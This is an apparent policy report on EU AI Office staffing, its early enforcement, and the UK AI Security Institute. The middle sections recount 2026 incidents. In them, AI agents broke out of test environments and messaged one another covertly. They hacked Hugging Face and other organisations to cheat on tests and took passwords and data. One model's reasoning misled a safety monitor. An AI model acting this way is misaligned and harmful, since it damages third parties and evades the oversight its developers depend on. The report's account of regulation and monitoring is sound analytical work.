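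Applications to join the panel closed on 14 September 2025, according to FCT's *Call experts for the European Commission's AI Scientific Panel* (2025). The panel first met about ten months later, judging by a Commission press release of 30 July 2026 that described the meeting as recent. The members are advisers with other jobs, so they can't follow a company from day to day. Unless the Office shares what it learns from providers, they will also have to base their alerts mostly on public information.

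### How many people work there

Reports of the Office's size range from 36 people to 165, mainly because they count different things. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units. Two of them, Regulation and Compliance (A2) and AI Safety (A3), do most of the enforcement. The other four deal with matters such as robotics research, innovation policy and AI in health.

The Commission's early plans were vague about this distinction. In early 2024 it expected the whole Office to need about 100 staff, 20 of them transferred from elsewhere in the Commission. It told member states that it had not counted on any additional financing in the EU's 2021–2027 budget (Euronews, 2024). In May 2024 the Commission said the Office would employ more than 140 people when it started work in June (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024).

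The AI Office took about two years to grow to more than 140 staff. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave that figure in June 2026 in a reply to a Polish MEP, Piotr Müller, and said that more than 40 of the staff worked in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36. By then the Commission was advertising more posts (European Commission, *Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026).

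| Who is counted | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Office | About 85 | December 2024 | Voss |
| Whole Office | 100 | May 2025 | Kroet |
| Whole Office | More than 125 | About September 2025 | Transformer |
| Whole Office | More than 140 | June 2026 | Pisonero Hernández |
| Units A2 and A3 together | 71 | July 2026 | Politis |
| Unit A3 (AI Safety) | More than 40 | June 2026 | Pisonero Hernández |
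| Unit A3 (AI Safety) | 36 | July 2026 | Stan |
| New posts in A2 and A3 | About 40 | During 2027 | European Commission |

Departures, or a different way of counting support staff, could explain the small gap between the two figures for the safety unit. The news site Forkast gives 165 as the headcount of the whole Office. That number looks like the older count of 125 plus the 40 posts planned for 2027. Adding those posts to Virkkunen's figure instead would give more than 180, if the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves.

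The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, so its figure is not directly comparable with these totals. Christoph, who cites the recommendation, does not explain how Pour Demain calculated the figure, so it is best treated as an advocate's target. The closest comparison is with the 71 people in the two enforcement units, though some of them work on other parts of the Act. Those units would have about 111 people if all 40 new posts were filled.

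The number of enforcement staff has probably more than doubled since December 2024, when Voss counted only about 30 people working specifically on the AI Act. But the Office also has more to do, because the omnibus put it in charge of AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire 53 people for the additional work.

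National authorities, which enforce many of the other rules, are also behind schedule. Member states had to name a single point of contact by 2 August 2025, but Marcelin found contacts for only 8 of the 27 on the Commission's list in March 2026.

The safety unit's coverage is thin. If its 36 people dealt only with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, each company would get about seven. Those seven would have to cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, as well as develop the tests and read the company's documents.

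### Why hiring is slow

Pay is an obvious obstacle to hiring. In early 2024 the Commission advertised for technology specialists to oversee general-purpose models. *The AI Office is hiring*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, estimated that someone with two years' experience who moved to Brussels would take home about 4,180 euros a month, rising to about 6,170 euros with more than five years' experience and two small children. Transformer found lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 a year in later advertisements, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to offer more.

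The contracts are also short. Those advertised in July 2026 start at one year and can run for at most six. A specialist who leaves a permanent job for one takes a considerable risk, and the Office will have to let its contract staff go just as they become its most experienced people.

Candidates must be EU citizens and speak two EU languages, which excludes most people who have worked on frontier models. There is also pressure to balance hires across the 27 nationalities, although Baneth doubts that any written rule requires it. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small. Many of these people move to the United States for higher pay, or prefer cities such as London or Paris to Brussels.

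The Commission can make exceptions to the citizenship requirement. In 2023 it appointed an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and said that EU rules allowed this. She withdrew after politicians, including the French president, Emmanuel Macron, criticised the appointment. The Commission could probably hire an American or British evaluator for a senior post, but might not want to face similar criticism.

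An applicant for a contract post registers in a database run by EPSO, the EU's recruitment office, and waits for a suitable vacancy. The European Commission may then invite the applicant to a multiple-choice test and an interview, but neither commits it to offering a job. Applications for the first technology specialists closed on 27 March 2024, with interviews expected from late spring to autumn. In December the Commission said recruitment was still under way. The 2024 rounds eventually produced 27 specialists.

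Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. The latest round may be no faster, since applications closed on 8 September 2026 for posts that will open during 2027 if the budget allows.

The staffing problem is partly due to a shortage of talent, but governments control much of it. The Office has attracted strong researchers despite the pay, including Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AISI. AISI, which can pay more than the usual civil-service rates and hire most nationalities, has grown much faster than the Office. EU institutions could change the number of posts, the length of contracts and the months-long hiring procedure even if the supply of AI experts stayed the same.

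### Nineteen months to appoint an adviser

The search for a lead scientific adviser shows how these obstacles combine. The adviser leads the Office's scientific work on general-purpose models, especially their testing. *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the Commission first looked within the EU institutions, found nobody suitable, and opened the search to outsiders in October 2024. It also reported that the appointment had already become caught up in internal politics.

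The European Commission accepted applications for its *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) vacancy from 15 November to 13 December. The basic salary was about 13,500 to 15,000 euros a month, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024). Dozens of people applied, but the post was still empty when Kroet reported on it in May 2025. The Commission said it would prefer a European. On 30 July 2026, three days before the enforcement powers took effect, the Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI-enabled systems.

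That was nineteen and a half months after applications closed. Even at the slowest of METR's three doubling times, models' time horizons grow about eightfold in that period. Meanwhile the drafters finished the Code of Practice, the duties for providers began, and the Office supervised companies for almost a year without its most senior scientist.

Low pay is a weak explanation for the delay because dozens of people applied, although few of them may have had the right expertise. The nationality preference, internal politics and slow procedures seem more likely causes. The practical damage from the delay is hard to judge because the safety unit already had technical staff who could do much of the work.

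### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. That date fits Euractiv's report two days later that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Some later coverage makes the requests look more recent, such as Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), which was published on 1 September.

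The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv, which interviewed Virkkunen. It chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

The Commission sent questions about safety to a smaller group of providers, which included some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen would not name them, and said that the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them for months. The Commission asked the group how they protected their models against theft by people and by AI, how they monitored models after release, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, and what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations.

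Mätzler's description is consistent with this. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which include risk assessment and security. The term is also used in EU competition law, where a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a simple request but not for ignoring one. The Commission can then follow up with a binding decision.

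Before the copyright requests, the Office lacked only the legal power to make companies publish a summary, and legislators had withheld that power until August 2026. Fast-moving technology and a shortage of specialists had little to do with the delay. Anyone could see which companies had not published a summary, and the Office had already asked some of them informally.

The safety requests are different, because only the companies know how they guard their models or what they learn from monitoring them. The Office can write these requests quickly, but it needs people with technical experience to judge whether the answers are complete.

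Christoph had suggested in May that the Office write early to everyone who had signed the Code, to make requests a routine part of supervision. A regulator that waits for an accident has to learn how a company works in the middle of a crisis. The Office did write early, but only to some of the signatories. That was sensible given its size, though it depends on the close informal contacts having produced equally good information from the others. In the autumn the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, this time about specific safety incidents.

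### The dispute over self-declared compliance

Critics argue that the Office is too small to check what companies tell it. In December 2024 Voss called the Office "massively understaffed" and wanted more than 200 people in units A2 and A3 by the end of 2025. Virkkunen had promised 200 people by then for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and Voss thought frontier AI deserved the same. In July 2026 the two units had 71 people.

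An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 took the criticism further. Three civil-society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote it with two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as how much computing power a company used or how a model scored in safety tests. They also want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

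The letter identifies a real weakness, which is that the Commission relies on providers for information about their own models. A provider notifies the Commission when its model crosses the Act's threshold for systemic risk, which is based on training computation. The provider also assesses the risks, runs most of the tests and writes the report on the results. If the Commission requests more information, it gets more documents from the same company. It can fine a provider for a false answer, but only if somebody finds out that the answer is false.

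The Commission's account of its capacity is more positive. In her reply to Müller, Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provided support. She added that access to models would become mandatory in August where necessary. After the first requests, she said the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, Boursorama reported. The Office has also set up a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations. Their reports could reveal information that a company leaves out of its answers.

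Both sides may be right, because they are talking about different tasks. Forty people, most of them technical, can ask good questions and recognise evasive answers, but they would find it much harder to repeat a developer's whole test programme, which can include more than 200 benchmarks for a single model.

The Office would need to repeat only a few of a company's tests, however. It could choose them without warning and use Article 92 to get access to the same version of the model. A company that did not know which results the Office would check would have a strong incentive to report all of them accurately. Tax authorities audit a small share of returns for the same reason. Spot checks seem possible with the present staff, at least for a few models a year, and the 40 new posts would allow more. The checks would work less well for claims about computing power, which officials would have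 to compare with data-centre records or chip purchases, and for tests that a model can recognise and respond to by changing its behaviour.

Speed will be a problem even if the Office finds a violation. The Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023, a few months after the relevant duties began, and fined it 120 million euros in December 2025. A case under the AI Act that began now and took as long would end in late 2028, when the model would probably be several generations old. Binding commitments under Article 93 could be much quicker, because the Commission does not have to prove an infringement first, but the company has to offer them.

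## The AI agent incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, two frontier developers disclosed that AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Three of Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations that Anthropic has not named. In both cases the tests measured hacking ability, so the models had instructions to attack practice targets, but nobody had told them to attack real ones.

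| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems. Anthropic finds out in August. |
| April | The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July takes place. |
| Late May | OpenAI's agents reach the internet, and one internal team notices. |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the agents' activity, but the test continues. |
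| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes a compromised server offline, then resumes testing. |
| 9–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts them off. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 24 July | Anthropic finds three incidents of its own. |
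| 27 July | Anthropic begins notifying the three organisations. |
| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public. |
| 2 August | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full findings. |
| 14 October | News breaks that the Commission has sent both companies formal requests. |
| 4 December | News breaks that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings. |

### What OpenAI knew, and when

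OpenAI had several warnings before the attack, as it acknowledged on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). During training in May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another on a shared server. Some also used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed examples of both in late May.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the server failed, and the security team took it offline. The response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

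The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Most of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, while others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July.

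Hugging Face, the victim, knew about the attack before the developer did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of Thursday 16 July, it wrote that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the last hostile action to Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut off access, so the company must have known by then. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents were responsible but not which model they used.

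OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an alert about OpenAI's internal network started a new investigation, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same agents.

Early accounts differed on who had found the problem. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its own security team had discovered the activity, while HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that OpenAI became aware only after Hugging Face's disclosure. The later timeline shows that OpenAI's staff found the activity on their own network three days after Hugging Face had gone public, and that evidence from Hugging Face helped them connect it to the attack.

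It is less clear when any authority knew. Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July but did not name the agencies. OpenAI told the AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but the date is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI met the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, which The Next Web notes in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Counted from 20 July, that deadline would have fallen on 25 July.

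### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began the check on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had found three incidents by 24 July. It described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), after reviewing 141,006 test runs.

Anthropic's incidents had a more mundane cause than OpenAI's. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the test environment, left the environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. In the most serious incident, a model obtained passwords and reached several hundred rows of data in a real company's database. Another model stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real.

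None of the three organisations had contacted Anthropic about the intrusions. Anthropic sent notifications on 27 July but had reached only two of the three when it disclosed the intrusions publicly, and neither of those two had noticed anything. The earliest intrusion dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

The first search had missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for an outside review by METR. Anthropic reported in September that it had then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. By then it had notified everyone affected.

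There is no public date for when Anthropic told a regulator, and its July statement does not mention one. Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office before the formal requests that became public in October, but it is not known whether it did so in July, August or September.

### The pauses in training

OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests on 19 July, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the internal research model. It also paused research in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then resumed it in stages.

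On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, but it did not give the dates. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

Besides the attack, another reason for this was early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming OpenAI model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety policy. In this case there is a record of the company telling a government. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

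Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers and briefly paused its own tests. It also stopped using higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, when the company published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

No regulator is known to have ordered any of these pauses, and the AI Office could not have done so in July. The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. OpenAI now requires closer monitoring of its advanced models during training and testing, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them. A competitor that skipped such monitoring would save the cost of that extra computing power.

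### Whether the AI Act covers a model under test

The AI Act required OpenAI to report the attack only if the Act covered the models involved and the attack was a "serious incident". Both conditions are disputed.

The Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial outside a laboratory to gather data. That definition does not fit accidents well, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the rule applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed environment.

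On a narrow reading, the exemption puts both companies' tests outside the Act. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market and that the reporting duty in Article 55 is tied to market access. In October, lawyers made a similar argument about the exemption. The exemption is sensible policy because a developer has to find out what a model can do before deciding whether to sell it, and might test less if every test carried the duties of a finished product.

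The Institute for Law & AI argues that the AI Office should interpret the duty to report incidents broadly, to serve its purpose of warning the Office about dangers it would otherwise not hear of. GPT-5.6 Sol is central to this argument because OpenAI had released the model before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, and Sol agents copied some of the private data. The Institute argues that if Sol's part in the attack brought the incident under the Act, OpenAI's report would also have to cover the research model that did most of the damage.

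This seems plausible for OpenAI but depends heavily on the coincidence of a release on 9 July, since a month earlier neither model would have been on the market. It is also harder to apply to Anthropic, whose incidents happened in tests that the company normally runs before release. Some lawyers avoid the problem by arguing that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, and that only enforcement has to wait for the launch. Their reading would still not cover a research model that its developer never planned to sell.

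Other arguments for a broad scope also have limits. Apollo Research concludes that using a model inside a company can bring the model under the Act, unless the company developed and used it solely for scientific research. OpenAI could argue that its internal model fits this exception exactly, and Apollo itself calls the treatment of internal use an open question. The position paper *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warned that the Act's duties could apply to many more research activities than scientists realised.

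### What makes an incident serious

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Act lists the kinds of harm that make an incident serious:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
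- violations of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular use, such as software in a hospital, and did not adapt it when they added the rules for general-purpose models. The Institute for Law & AI finds that harm to property is the only part of the definition that could plausibly cover the Hugging Face attack, and that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The agents stole passwords and data but damaged nothing physical, so on that reading OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

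The Commission takes a broader view in its guidelines, which count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. One of its examples is "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of a secure environment, so the category covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches that their models contributed to, directly or indirectly.

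Neither document binds a court, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, so they would find it awkward to argue that a break-in by their own models was not reportable. The purposive reading is therefore fairly strong on what counts as serious, but weaker on scope, because the exemption for testing is in the law itself.

OpenAI's reporting has been uneven. It told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but not about one in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages. Some of those packages tried to steal users' passwords. The company has not said whether it reported the June breach of an Australian government health portal. It did report that agents took over a German wiki, where The Next Web found no theft or measurable harm.

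The company may have had good reasons for each decision, but the severity of the incidents does not easily explain the pattern. A regulator that relies on such reports will get a partial picture and will not know what is missing. The victims' duties are clearer. HSF Kramer notes that an organisation must assess and report a personal data breach in the usual way even if the attacker was an AI agent.

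### From requests to possible proceedings

Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the security questions in the AI Office's August requests included whether models ran in environments they could not break out of.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's summary in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

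The Commission wanted more detail about the break-ins and asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Neither company had made this clear in its main public statements, although Anthropic had known its victims' names since July.

Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a case.

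The same people said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Providers have a separate duty to assess and reduce the risks of their models, so a case on that basis would not depend on whether the attacks were "serious incidents". The Commission may therefore have found a way around the weaker part of the Act's wording, but it would still have to overcome the exemption for testing, which is the harder legal question.

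### Where the time went

More than six months passed between the first warning inside OpenAI and the reports of possible proceedings.

| Interval | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's team notices internet access (about 26 May) to OpenAI's link with Hugging Face (20 July) | About 55 days | Information that did not reach the right people at OpenAI |
| Public disclosure (21 July) to the Office's powers (2 August) | 12 days | A date set by law |
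| The Office's powers to its first formal requests (24 August) | 22 days | Procedure |
| First formal requests to news of requests about the incidents (14 October) | 51 days | Incomplete documents, and perhaps unclear law |
| News of those requests to news of possible proceedings (4 December) | 51 days | Waiting for replies, assessing them, and probably unclear law |

Missing information explains almost everything before 20 July, because OpenAI could not have reported an attack it did not know its agents had carried out. But this was partly due to how the company handled information, since its staff had seen warning signs in May and June. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A legal duty to report near misses might also have led someone to pass the warnings on. The Institute for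 Law & AI would like the AI Office to clarify that duty.

After 30 July, the Office knew that both sets of incidents had happened and roughly how, but it lacked the details to judge whether the companies had assessed the risks properly. Unclear law probably delayed the decision to open a case more than it delayed the questions to companies, because the Commission can request information without proving a violation. It is uncertain how much each factor contributed to the last two intervals, since the public record does not show when the Office sent its requests or received replies. There is also no direct evidence that a staff shortage delayed this investigation, although the safety unit had only about 40 people and plenty of other work.

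### The case for a careful pace

The early accounts of both incidents were incomplete, and some of the corrections mattered legally. On 21 July OpenAI called its most capable model in the attack a "pre-release" model. A week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release, which makes the exemption for testing much easier to invoke. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September it withdrew that judgment for lack of evidence, having found that its models had tended to dismiss signs that their targets were real. METR then began an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. A Commission decision in August would have relied on accounts that the companies later revised.

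The first case will also set a precedent. If the Commission lost in the EU's courts over the exemption, it could find it much harder to act on later accidents during testing. Both companies had also disclosed more than the law clearly required, and punishing them quickly might discourage other developers from reporting. For this reason, the Institute for Law & AI suggests protecting companies that report, as aviation regulators do. The immediate danger had also fallen once both companies stopped the tests.

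These are good reasons to take time over a formal case, but weaker reasons to delay simple questions, such as whether any victim was in the EU. Anthropic, at least, could probably have answered that in the first week of August. The underlying problem also remained. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30% of the time, though Anthropic was unsure how well the simulation predicted real behaviour. One of its new monitoring systems would also have missed the original Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. The Office had good reason to check the fixes early, even if it needed until winter to decide whether the companies had broken the law.

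## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Rishi Sunak's government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests frontier models, often before their release, but relies on developers' cooperation because it has no legal power to make them share models or information. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, but the unit that would test it has only about 40 people, less than half the number of technical specialists at AISI.

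Under this arrangement, AISI had already tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major frontier developers by 14 July 2026, according to DSIT's annual report of that date (DSIT, 2026). The AI Office gained the power to demand a model for testing less than three weeks later.

### Staff, money and computing power

Transformer reported that AISI employed about 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical staff. In its 2026 report, DSIT gave a figure of just over 100 technical staff. AISI may therefore have added only about ten technical staff in most of a year. Departures may have offset some of its hiring, or DSIT may have rounded down.

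AISI started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI's testing, research and work on technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement gives a total, not a yearly amount, so how much AISI's annual budget will grow is unclear. The government has also mentioned £500 million from the same Budget, but that sum covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing.

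AISI promises recruits "ample compute" but doesn't say how much computing power that means. Whether it has enough depends on the test. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a July research briefing in which AISI warned that lower-budget tests can understate how dangerous a model is and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

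A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a system each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of getting in at least once in n attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.98^n

The chance of at least one success is then 18% in 10 attempts and 87% in 100. A tester whose budget allowed only 10 attempts would probably conclude that the model could not do the task, while a criminal who made 100 would probably succeed. AISI has released a tool called optstop that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough and keeps running where uncertainty is high. This lets AISI learn more from a given budget, but it would struggle to match the roughly 700,000 GPU hours that OpenAI used to attack GPT-5.6.

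### Pay and recruitment

AISI gets around civil-service pay by splitting each salary into a modest base and a "technical allowance", which makes up about 40% to 50% of the total. The figures below come from AISI's job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, which closed on 30 August 2026.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
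| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

AISI also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension. The post is outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff, on the grounds that it requires deep expertise in frontier AI. The top salary is worth roughly $196,000 at the exchange rate Transformer used, compared with $120,000 at the top of the AI Office's advertised range, although the gap is smaller after tax. Both are far below the seven-figure packages at leading AI companies, so pay can explain why AISI recruits more successfully than the AI Office, but not why people leave AI developers to join AISI.

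Early access to models probably helps the institute recruit researchers. The institute advertises pre-release access to several frontier models, freedom to pursue research without pressure to ship a product, and direct lines to the Prime Minister's office. Few places outside the AI companies offer that combination to researchers who want to study dangerous capabilities. Geoffrey Irving came from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and recruits like these make it easier to attract others.

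AISI can consider applicants of almost any nationality, while the AI Office generally needs EU citizens. But AISI's advertised post requires a security clearance for which candidates should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. A researcher moving from San Francisco might therefore meet the nationality rules but have trouble getting the clearance.

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, told Transformer that the government had freed the institute from much of Westminster's bureaucracy so that it could work like a start-up. The selection process is still long. Candidates for the programme manager's post send a CV and a cover note, have a screening interview, complete a take-home exercise, and then have three more interviews. But AISI considers applications as they arrive instead of waiting for a deadline and, unlike the European Commission with contract staff, it doesn't put candidates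 in a general database to wait for a vacancy.

Little is public about how long AISI's staff stay. Friederike Grosse-Holz left for the AI Office, and at least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025. Adam Beaumont was director in December 2025, when AISI published his review of the year. Henry de Zoete was director by September 2026, and in November he shared the title with Nate Burnikell. These moves are too few to calculate a turnover rate.

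### When AISI's own test went wrong

AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team tests how well models can hack, work without supervision and do AI research. It uses two main kinds of exercise to test hacking. In a "capture the flag" task, the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, which is a simulated network, the model has to link many steps together, as a real intruder would.

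The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of one of these tests in 2026, a hacking evaluation that went wrong and that AISI had reported on in August. Testers gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to take sustained action against real people, well beyond their task.

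AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and promised three changes before it would resume them: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of the design of the tests and their environments. Several of its teams worked on this with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. On 1 October AISI announced that it could resume most testing.

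The companies' break-ins that summer had similar causes, so a public tester with experienced staff is not automatically safer. AISI does seem to have published quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI released several important models in September, but because of the pause, AISI could not have run its most dangerous hacking tests for most of that month, even with full access to the models.

On 28 September the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder tampers with software that other people will install. OpenAI's agents had done something similar outside a simulation in May, in the RubyGems incident, so the finding is relevant outside simulations. However, AISI could not order OpenAI to retrain the model or delay it.

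### What testing before release can miss

On 12 October the AI Security Institute argued in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risks and oversee their models. It was especially concerned that risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model.

AISI is best known for testing models shortly before release, but this testing does not show what a model did during training. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so a pre-deployment test would not have caught the problem, however good the testers were. To detect this kind of risk, AISI would need access to training runs and to developers' internal use of their models, which are more commercially sensitive than a finished product.

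On 29 November, AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, and AISI published the text the next day as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof those methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A good test result today is therefore weak evidence about next year's models, whoever does the testing. The directors were also highly uncertain about how far AI companies could automate their own research, a question that even AISI's privileged access had not settled.

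AISI hopes to develop good practice with the companies rather than turn its guidance into requirements. Some of that practice may later become part of formal technical standards, but these can take a long time to produce, as the EU found with its rules for high-risk systems.

### Seventeen days without new models

AISI's dependence on consent became a practical problem in September 2026. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies" and that the US government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners.

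On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) would not get to test these models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI, after Claude Mythos 5.1, which it initially offered only to a group of US organisations.

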